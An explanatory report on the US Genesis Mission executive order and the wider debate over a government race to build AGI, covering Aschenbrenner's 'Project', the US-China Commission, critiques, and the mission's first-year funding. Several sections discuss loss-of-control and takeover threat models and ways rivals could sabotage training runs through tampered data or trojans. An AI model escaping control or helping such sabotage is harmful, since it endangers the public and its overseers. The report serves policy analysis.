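# The Genesis Mission and the debate over a "Manhattan Project for AI"

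## Proposals for a government race to build AGI

The Genesis Mission is a programme of the United States Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some commentators saw the mission as the start of a government race to build human-level AI, while others saw it as a science programme that had only borrowed the Manhattan Project's name.

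By then people had been arguing about such a race for more than a year. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a prediction that the US government would take charge of building advanced AI to get there before China. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the US-China Commission), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund such a race. This report calls these two texts the race proposals. Most of the objections to them also predate the order.

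### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at all, or nearly all, intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. There is no agreed test for either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here.

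People who worry about a race usually expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence. Because AI research is an intellectual task, an AGI could do it, and the better AI it produced could do it better still. This loop is usually called an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates it with a single AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace and is then copied 10,000 times. Even if all those copies, working around the clock, sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of progress would take one year.

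If that is right, a lead of a few months at the AGI stage could become a lead of years. Sceptics reply that procuring, producing and adopting an invention still takes time, however clever the inventor is. Much of the disagreement about a government race is over whether a short lead would grow in this way.

### The original Manhattan Project

The United States ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946 with British and Canadian help. Its one goal was to build an atomic bomb, and those involved knew they had reached it when the first device exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Major General Leslie Groves commanded the project for the Army, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the weapons.

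At its peak the Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people. It cost nearly $2 billion at the time, or about $28 billion in 2025 dollars by the GDP deflator, an index of prices across the whole economy. Over 80 per cent of the money went on building and running the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium.

The Manhattan Project was also secret. Most members of Congress did not know what they were funding, and neither did Harry Truman while he was vice president, but Soviet spies still infiltrated the project.

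The American effort to build an atomic bomb started slowly. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt about the bomb, but the first grant, in February 1940, was only $6,000. Even when the Army took over in 1942, the officer in charge of supply priorities would give the project only an AA-3 rating for most purposes, the same as a TNT plant in Pennsylvania.

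### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says the company treated his request for outside experts' feedback on a safety document as a leak. He then launched an investment fund for AGI alongside a 165-page essay series, *Situational Awareness*, so he had a financial stake in the trend he was describing. The part about government is titled *The Project*, his name for the state-led effort he expected.

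He extrapolated from trends in spending, chips and algorithms, which were all advancing so fast that he counted progress in factors of ten. By 2025 or 2026, he expected AI to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, he expected AI agents that could do the job of a remote employee, including much of software engineering. Kannegieter (2024), in the national-security site Lawfare, objected that these dates rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The direction of his forecast has held up better than that criticism suggested. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that we are arguably seeing the early stages of the feedback loop, because AI coding agents now have a crucial role in building AI.

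Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months in superintelligence might decide a war, and that the whole US arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He put AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons and expected officials to do the same as soon as they believed it was close. He thought this shift would be sudden, as in March 2020, when the country went from dismissing Covid to shutting down within weeks and Congress approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP.

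Leopold Aschenbrenner's main argument against leaving AI companies as they were, with the Pentagon as a customer, was that their work could be stolen. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. He thought the companies' security was so poor that China could take both the weights and the research behind them. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), highlighted his warning that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Keeping out a determined intelligence service would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, offices built for classified work and guards on the data centres. Aschenbrenner doubted that any private firm could manage this.

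He also worried that a start-up chief executive in sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept the US military in check. He argued that competing companies would be tempted to rush through the intelligence explosion, while a single project with a comfortable lead could use part of it to slow down and check that its systems were under control.

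Aschenbrenner envisaged a looser organisation than the Manhattan Project. The leading AI companies would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge their efforts in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, perhaps under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027 and The Project to be running by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. The intelligence explosion would be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would arrive by 2030.

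All of that is prediction, and he insists that his main claim is descriptive. What he recommends is a shorter list, and most of it takes the prediction for granted:

- start early, because a government that steps in halfway through an intelligence explosion will find the secrets already gone
- involve Congress this time, with Senate confirmation for key officials
- build the technology with allied democracies, and offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they agree not to build superintelligence themselves

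His forecast and his advice are hard to tell apart in places. He calls The Project the only sane option, which is advocacy, and then admits that he is not confident a government would run it competently. The distinction still matters, because his forecast could fail even if his advice was good, and a government could take over AI without following any of the advice.

### The US-China Commission's recommendation

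The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024, recommends that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This is the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security.

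The commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and add that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched people would meet the first description but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. It is therefore hard to tell from the text what would have counted as success for the programme, whereas the Manhattan Project had the clear goal of building an atomic bomb.

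Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so that they could plan beyond a single year's budget. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to items in the AI supply chain. DX is the top grade in the system that determines which orders suppliers must fill first, so a chip maker would have to fill a DX order before those of its commercial customers. In 1942, Manhattan Project officers had to work with a lower priority rating, AA-3.

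The commissioners ask for "associated funding" but don't specify a sum, which agency would run the programme, or when it should finish. Their recommendation contains no safety measures. Aschenbrenner, not the commissioners, proposed merging companies and moving researchers to a secret site, but readers often confuse the two proposals.

Two commissioners gave more detail in an interview with Axios in February 2025. Michael Kuiken said that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about humans losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the US government had the capability than China's, and that the country would have to confront risks "along the way". His answer addressed who should own AGI but not how anyone would control it. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was not troubled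 by the administration's light-touch regulation and worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

### Was China racing?

Both proposals presuppose a rival in the race to build AGI. When the Commission's report came out, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics who looked for evidence of this in the report, which is nearly 800 pages long, found AGI mentioned only in the passages that recommend building it. They also found several mentions of "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, which casts doubt on the report's technical review. China's best-known AI plan, from 2017, aims for world leadership in AI by 2030, but its targets, such as an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, look like ordinary industrial policy.

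Kuiken's best answer is that waiting for proof is risky. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. The interview took place just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model much closer to the best American models than many expected. A public plan from 2017 is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024.

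This is a decent argument for watching China closely and not falling behind, but a weaker one for a race, because it would apply equally if China had no AGI programme. Nearly two years later, Rendall and colleagues still thought it "far from clear" that the two countries were racing. They saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The US government had meanwhile let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be surprising during a race. They worry that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying that it already is.

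### Does the government need to take over?

Another objection is that a government takeover doesn't follow even if most of Aschenbrenner's premises are true, including those about AGI and its military importance. Electricity, steel, explosives and computing all became essential to war, but the government remained a customer for each, often not even the largest one. It keeps only the last few steps of weapons production secret. An air force has to guard a bomber's blueprints, for example, but not the power station that runs the factory. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls nearly the whole production chain.

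How much work it takes to put a model to military use determines which of these AI resembles. Aschenbrenner's own series reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved about 2 per cent of the problems on a test of real software-engineering tasks, but 14 to 23 per cent when used inside Devin, a product that wraps a model in tools and a working procedure. If so much of the value comes from what people build around a model, the government could guard its own tools and data and let the underlying model stay commercial.

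A small team can build the wrapping around a model in months, while training the best models takes enormous clusters of scarce chips, so the model is the part a rival would most like to steal. Unlike someone who steals electricity, a thief who copies the weights has the whole model and can run it at home. This seems to me the stronger side of the argument on security.

This argument supports only tight security, which regulation or a contract could provide. The two sides are also closer than they look, since Aschenbrenner says his scheme does not require literal nationalisation and calls it "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. They disagree mainly about who would be in command once the system works.

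### The Apollo alternative

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) supports a national AGI programme but argues that the Commission picked the wrong model for it. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. By their estimate, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion today. (This is far above the $28 billion given earlier because it is adjusted for the size of the economy instead of for prices.) But the government ran the Manhattan Project as a classified military programme aimed at a single use, while Apollo was public and civilian, and its technologies spread into many industries.

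Their case rests on the claim that AGI will be a general-purpose technology, not a "wonder weapon". If so, the country whose hospitals, schools, firms and armed forces use it best will gain the most, and using it well requires public trust. They argue that secrecy would damage that trust and cite nuclear power, which is still associated with the bomb even though, by their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They add that a race to build giant projects would favour China, which plans 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. Their own programme would fund AI education, help for small businesses, safety research, new energy supply and research into methods that companies neglect.

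Kuiken had already partly replied in the Axios interview that Apollo and the Manhattan Project were both contracts with industry. That's true, so the choice of name settles less about organisation than it seems to. But his reply doesn't address secrecy. Aschenbrenner's point about theft has some force even if one accepts Chessen and Martell's argument, since they agree that models costing up to $100 billion to train will need protection from thieves. An Apollo programme for AI would have to keep its model weights secret while being open about its uses. That seems possible to me, but such a programme would be less open than the comparison with Apollo suggests.

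### Would rivals sabotage it?

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, take the military stakes as seriously as Aschenbrenner does but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that China would try to stop an American project to build AGI. Its success could leave China at the mercy of the United States and would threaten China's survival, while losing control of the AGI would threaten everyone's.

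A rival state could sabotage such a project in many ways. Its spies could find out what to target, insiders could tamper with the training data, and hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants and, at the extreme, to missile strikes. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long as building normal ones, and insiders could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a national project that used existing suppliers could also end up with Chinese trojan horses inside its data centres.

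"Superintelligence Strategy" describes the Commission's plan as a compound in the desert that would build superintelligence to gain a "strategic monopoly", but the Commission's recommendation includes neither a compound nor that goal. The description fits Aschenbrenner's proposal better. The argument in "Superintelligence Strategy" is strongest against a project that is visibly trying to dominate everyone else.

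There are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would follow so reliably. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, cyberattacks might fail, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over a seemingly harmless activity. Rendall and colleagues, who raise these objections, still don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government that could see an intelligence explosion happening abroad might take a similar risk.

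### Does a lead buy safety?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, then losing control of it would mean losing control of something stronger than any army. The advantage would also have to arrive suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt slow progress, and that would leave the least time to work out how to control the system.

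This directly challenges Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman ask why China would do nothing while the United States was ahead. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there is no race to win. It might be deceived about American progress, which is unlikely for a project that uses so much power and so many chips. Or it might expect to win, in which case the race is close and the United States has no lead to use. I think they miss a fourth possibility, that China understands the situation but is afraid to attack a nuclear power. They say a limited strike or a cyberattack might look containable, though, so China would have to be afraid to try those too.

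They also dispute the chain-of-command argument, in which Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to restrain whoever runs The Project. If superintelligence can overpower foreign armies, they argue, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts. The public would have little say in choosing those people if the project were secret and rushed.

Their alternative is for both countries to hold back. The usual reply is that this is a prisoner's dilemma, where racing pays whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman think it's a trust dilemma, where each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, with the American one first, come out like this:

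| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States assigns probability *p* to China holding back, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold matters little, but the example shows that holding back may require little trust when a race is bad enough for both sides.

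Katzke and Futerman also give an example that favours racing. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government cares only about its own survival, and regards a Chinese superintelligence as just as bad as an uncontrolled one, it will race. Its estimate of the chance that China will build superintelligence would have to fall below 10 per cent to change its mind.

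An agreement to pause would require some way to check what China is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this, for the same reason they think a project would be hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues are not, because they think armed forces want the same dangerous capabilities that a pause would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Even a working inspection system might eventually stop working. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, and inspectors who count large data centres would not detect that.

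## What the executive order says

Trump signed Executive Order 14363 (the order) on 24 November 2025. It binds only the federal agencies that answer to the president, whereas Aschenbrenner's prediction and the US-China Commission's advice to Congress bound no one. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), runs to just over four pages.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

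The order's opening section makes the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Trump first describes America as being in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, then says the country's challenges require "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He calls that project "instrumental to our victory in World War II" and "a critical basis for the foundation" of the Department of Energy and its national laboratories. Several of the department's 17 laboratories grew out of the wartime programme, so Trump had an obvious reason to mention it whatever the mission's aims were.

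The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, released the same day, cites "the legacy of the Apollo Program" as the inspiration and does not mention the Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright named both programmes in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Five days earlier, his chief of staff, Carl Coe, had told a conference that the mission was "equivalent" to the Manhattan Project or the space race, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plans 'Genesis Mission' to Boost US AI Development* (2025).

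Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, and the White House compared it to Apollo on the same day. The comparisons are probably about the programme's scale and urgency, not secrecy or a weapon. A commentary from the legal-affairs outlet CAFE found it telling that Trump chose a programme that built a bomb over a scientific one like Apollo, but that reads too much into one sentence.

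### Who is in charge

The secretary of energy, Chris Wright, carries out the mission within the Department of Energy and may appoint someone to run it day to day. He chose Darío Gil, his under secretary for science and a former director of IBM Research. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body set up for that purpose.

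This gives Kratsios the broader role but Wright most of the work. Other participating agencies, which the order doesn't name, must use the mission's computing system for relevant research as far as their own missions and budgets allow. For this reason, *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), a legal analysis, calls the coordination between agencies "more aspirational."

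### The Platform

Most of the order concerns the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform), which the department must build and operate. It has to provide six things, as far as is practicable and lawful:

- computing power, from the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services
- AI frameworks, including agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine steps
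- tools for prediction, simulation and improving designs
- foundation models for particular sciences, meaning large models trained on broad data that researchers can adapt to many tasks
- secure access to data, whether government, public, company-owned or generated by the department's own computers
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct or assist

Much of this already existed separately. Gil (2025), in *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, told a House committee that the department and its nuclear-weapons agency were running the world's three most powerful publicly benchmarked supercomputers in December 2025. The plan to connect these resources wasn't new either. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*, notes that the Biden administration had launched a similar Department of Energy initiative, FASST, in 2024. It also promised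 to coordinate the laboratories' supercomputers and combine their data.

A later interview by Cindy Lee of the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in California, gives an example of joining them up. A government crop scientist might scan samples there, analyse the scans on a supercomputer in Illinois and share the results with other agricultural researchers. Dylan McReynolds, who runs data platforms at the facility, told Lee that his team could do all this before, but that shared tools for moving files, scheduling jobs and storing models made it easier.

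Getting the data may be harder than connecting the computers. According to *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, even the department's own laboratories use different networks, and visiting university scientists often keep their results on university systems. Combining the data requires legal agreements and trust, which an executive order can't create.

### How a search for a new material would work

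The administration calls the basic design a "closed loop". The phrase doesn't appear in the order, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) uses it for a system that trains scientific models and runs robotic laboratories. One of the department's examples is finding substitutes for scarce materials that the United States imports.

Suppose researchers want a magnet that needs less of a rare element. They would first train a model on federal records of what known materials contain, how they were made and how they behaved in tests. AI agents would use the model to search untried recipes, simulate the promising ones on a supercomputer and pick a few to make. A robotic laboratory would then mix and heat the ingredients and measure the results. The measurements, including those from failed recipes, would go back into the model to improve its next predictions.

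The physical steps limit how fast this can go, but CSIS cites a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical PhD student would manage in four years. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Gil told Congress in December 2025 that the department had already built some workflows in which supercomputers run experiments and adjust the next ones.

Gil also spoke of "self-improving AI models". In the magnet example, the model gets better at predicting magnets but not at AI research, so this isn't the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expected. Such models could still contribute to one indirectly, because semiconductors are one of the order's priority fields and better chips would help companies train better AI of every kind.

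### Deadlines

The order sets its deadlines in days from signing. These are the calendar dates:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Wright lists at least 20 science and technology challenges for the mission |
| 22 February 2026 | Wright identifies the computing, storage and networks available |
| 24 March 2026 | Wright identifies the first data and models, and plans how to add more |
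| 22 July 2026 | Wright reviews the robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct |
| 21 August 2026 | Wright seeks to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Wright sends the president the first annual report |

The challenges had to cover six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics. Kratsios then had 30 days to work with other agencies on a longer list, which Wright must update every year.

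Nearly all of these tasks are lists, plans and reviews. Only the August demonstration requires a working system, and Wright only has to "seek to" provide it. The mission's best-known target, doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, comes from the department's press release, not the order. When a congressman asked about the timeframe in December, Gil didn't give one, but he suggested measuring progress by computing capacity, data quality, what the models could solve and whether scientists used them.

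The annual report must cover the Platform's condition and users, scientific results, and partnerships with companies. It goes to the president through Kratsios and the White House budget director. The order doesn't require Wright to send it to Congress or publish it.

### Terms for companies

Companies can join the mission, but the order "does not impose obligations on private companies", according to the law firm Orrick in *Trump Launches AI "Genesis Mission"* (2025). It gives the government no power to merge AI companies, take over their models or inspect their work. It also leaves out the DX priority rating and the multiyear contracts with AI companies that the US-China Commission wanted.

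For those that do join, Wright must draw up standard agreements covering joint research and the sharing of data and models. He must also set rules on who owns an invention, who may license it and how a company can protect its trade secrets. These rules must cover discoveries from AI-directed experiments, where it may be hard to say whose idea it was. Outside users must pass vetting and follow strict rules on cybersecurity, classified information, privacy and exports.

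CAFE objects that taxpayers pay for the research now while the commercial terms come later. This is a fair complaint, since the order requires Wright to write "clear policies" on ownership but doesn't specify their contents or set a deadline. CAFE also says the order sets up partnerships with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. Those companies were among the partners announced for the mission, but the order names none of them.

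### What the order leaves out

The order does not mention AGI, superintelligence or China, although Gil called China the United States' "only peer competitor and adversary" when he testified two weeks later. Some readers still saw a race to AGI in the order. Tom Meuser wrote in a letter to the *Sun Journal*, a Maine newspaper, that the mission "ensures" that America will have full AGI systems.

The best support for that reading is the phrase "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" in the opening section, which is broad enough to cover general AI. But the foundation models that Wright must provide are "domain-specific", and none of his tasks involves building a model that can do everything a person can. The government could still have a separate AGI programme, but the order is not evidence of one.

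The order also contains very little on the safety of the AI systems themselves. Its protections cover who may use the Platform, how to keep out hackers and how to handle secret data. It doesn't require anyone to test a model before letting it direct a laboratory, or require a person to approve an AI agent's experiments. Existing laws and laboratory rules still apply, so the robots would still have some supervision.

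Those rules may not be enough, for example in biology. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that AI and automated laboratories could make it easier to enhance dangerous pathogens. Trump had ordered stronger oversight of such research in May 2025, including new screening rules for made-to-order genetic material, but several of the changes were still unfinished when he launched the mission. CSIS also worries that models trained on sensitive federal data could leak insights with military uses. Strict vetting of users would help with both problems, but it wouldn't catch a dangerous result that an approved user found by accident.

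### The draft order on state AI laws

Some coverage conflated the Genesis order with a different document that had leaked a few days earlier. That draft, titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", would have used lawsuits and the loss of federal funds to override state AI laws, according to Reuters' *Trump considering executive order to preempt state AI laws* (2025). *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the White House reportedly held the draft back while Congress debated a similar measure.

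The order Trump signed on 24 November does not mention state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) reported that day. Geo News's headline the next day, *Trump's 'Genesis Mission' launches national AI moonshot, forbidding state rules* (2025), was therefore wrong about state rules. Meuser likewise wrote that an order banning state regulation came with the mission.

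On 11 December, Trump signed a separate order on state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It sets up a task force to challenge the laws in court, puts some states' broadband funding at risk and calls for a proposal to put to Congress, but it does not ban the laws.

The law firm Mintz (2025) argued more carefully that, by treating AI as a matter of national security, Genesis laid the groundwork for overriding state laws. That is possible, but the December order's justification does not mention Genesis.

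### What Congress has to approve

The order doesn't name a sum of money. It uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, and a clause near the end applies the same condition to the whole text. An appropriation is money that Congress has authorised by law for an agency to spend. The Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without one, and the president's other powers cannot override this rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025). Congress usually sets the amount, the period and the purpose of an appropriation. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more than the amount available.

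A July 2025 budget law shows how these limits work. Congress gave the department $150 million, available until 30 September 2026, to prepare scientific data and begin work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering, according to ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*. The order doesn't mention this money, but Sokhansanj and Arnold think it matches the order's tasks. Wright could use it to prepare data for the Platform, but not to build a power station or sign new contracts in 2027.

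An order can therefore redirect existing money, staff and computers to a new goal, but it can't add to them. CSIS expects some in the department to lose out, such as research programmes that give up funding for the Platform and scientists who get less time on the supercomputers.

CAFE calls the appropriations wording a "constitutional fig leaf" and argues that Congress needs to authorise a programme this big and new. Congress agreed to fund the Human Genome Project after hearing from the director of the National Institutes of Health, and it passed several laws authorising NASA's work on Apollo. The Manhattan Project was an exception made during a declared war.

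This objection is weak against what the order requires in its first year, because a president can tell a department to list its computers, plan how to share its data and try out a system with money it already has. It is much stronger against the programme officials described at the launch. A programme on the scale of Apollo would need new money every year, and Congress would have good reason to ask for a say in its goals and a copy of its reports.

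On 2 December 2025, Representative Kennedy of Utah introduced the *GENESIS Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), whose only operative clause would give the order "the force and effect of law". A later president could then no longer revoke it alone. But the bill provided no money, and it would also write the order's dependence on appropriations into law.

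## What the Genesis Mission did in its first year

The order provided no money, so the Department of Energy paid for the mission from existing funds for most of its first year. The department first made awards to its own laboratories, then published a list of challenges and invited outside teams to apply. By October 2026 it had chosen 297 projects, and about 20 federal agencies had joined the mission.

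### From the first awards to 297 projects

In December 2025 the department announced $320 million in awards, mostly to the national laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois got $30 million to lead a consortium on self-improving scientific models. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host models and data for other researchers. Zhang noted that the department had opened some of these competitions in 2024, under President Joe Biden, so part of the first round was older work under a new name.

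The department published its 26 challenges in February 2026, including fusion power, water forecasting, cheaper buildings and nuclear clean-up. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that they drew largely on research already under way at the laboratories. Some have numerical targets. The nuclear power challenge, for example, is to develop reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. Others, such as training models on data from particle collisions and sky surveys to speed up physics, would be much harder to declare finished.

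In March the department invited proposals for $293 million in funding. Small (Phase I) awards were set at $500,000 to $750,000, and large (Phase II) awards at $6 million to $15 million over three years (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). More than 5,000 proposals came in, a record for the department.

On 22 July it chose 278 of them, or about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Selection only starts a negotiation, and the department can still withdraw the offer.

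On 8 October the department added 12 large awards worth $159 million and six small ones. It gives the new total as 297, although the earlier 278 awards and these 18 make 296. Gil had put the July awards at over $250 million. If the October money is in addition to that, the department has promised more than $400 million, well above the $293 million it first advertised.

### Three of the projects

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads one of the October projects, which will build a "digital twin" of SPARC, a fusion demonstration device. A digital twin is a computer model that imitates a real machine closely enough for operators to test settings on the model before risking them on the machine.

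The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a University of California San Diego project that will make a database of RNA structures five times larger. RNA is a molecule that carries genetic instructions and does other work in cells, and models trained on its structures might help engineer hardier crops. A good precedent is the Protein Data Bank, which began as a collection at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Google DeepMind later used the data bank to train AlphaFold, the protein-structure model that won its makers a Nobel Prize.

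The largest award is $60 million over three years, four times the advertised maximum. It goes to Prometheus, a project at Idaho National Laboratory that aims to halve reactor development time and operating costs, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

### The "more than $5 billion"

On the day of the July awards, Kratsios announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the mission. The 278 projects given awards will get only about a twentieth of that, but some reports mistook the total for the value of the awards. Skinner (2026), for instance, wrote that the projects would share up to $5 billion.

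The White House did not break the total down by agency. Officials gave some figures at that day's summit, which AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a physics-policy newsletter, and FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported:

| Agency | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | over $250 million for research awards | up to three years |
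| Defense | over $200 million | fiscal year 2026 |
| Defense | over $1.3 billion | fiscal year 2027 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | over $400 million for 20 test beds | not given |
| NSF | $100 million for datasets | not given |
| NASA | over $100 million (an estimate) | "the next few years" |

These come to about $2.35 billion, less than half of the total. The biggest item, Defense's $1.3 billion, was for a fiscal year that hadn't started and that Congress hadn't funded. The White House also listed datasets and research facilities among the agencies' contributions, so the total may include the value of things they already own.

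Very little of the $5 billion looks new. According to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kratsios told a House committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The agencies would therefore mostly be redirecting money or relabelling work they had already planned, though no official has said how much of the total falls into each category.

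The clearest new money is the $265 million that Congress approved in the July 2025 budget law, before the mission existed. It is made up of the $150 million and another $115 million for AI at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

Trump's budget request for 2027 would add $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the mission and build supercomputers. The House subcommittee responsible for the department's budget left this out of its bill, and in early July the Senate was still considering it.

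### What companies give and get

By 18 December 2025, 24 organisations had signed agreements with the department. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*. By July 2026 the mission's consortium had 41 members from industry, nonprofits and philanthropy, in addition to the laboratories and weapons plants.

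These members have promised over $800 million, in addition to the federal $5 billion. According to the Department of Energy (2026), this covers computing time and credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding. Google's share is $40 million in AI tokens (units of model use) and cloud credits. Such credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and they introduce scientists to its products.

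In return, members get access to the department's data, experts and facilities. Companies can also win awards, and 157 are taking part in the July projects. IFP supports these partnerships as long as federal scientists learn from industry and use its resources, and the government doesn't simply hand over money and data.

Chip makers also benefit from the department's need for computers. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* describes two machines the company is building with the department at Argonne. Equinox will have 10,000 NVIDIA AI chips and Solstice will have 100,000. That would be a big increase for government science, but companies have put over $100 billion into new data centres, and IFP doubts that the department can compete on computing power.

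### Did the demonstration and the annual report appear?

There is no public evidence that the demonstration due by 21 August took place. Early in 2026 Gil told FedScoop that the department would show "quite a lot of results this year". At the time, the department was preparing a first working product but had not chosen a format. At the July summit, researchers gave four three-minute talks on recent progress in mathematics, imaging, the electricity grid and national security, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026). The White House science office issued no press release between 22 July and 2 September.

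The department may have held the demonstration privately, since the order didn't require a public one. Some of the Platform seems to exist, because in July the department promised award winners access to its AI agents, models and supercomputers.

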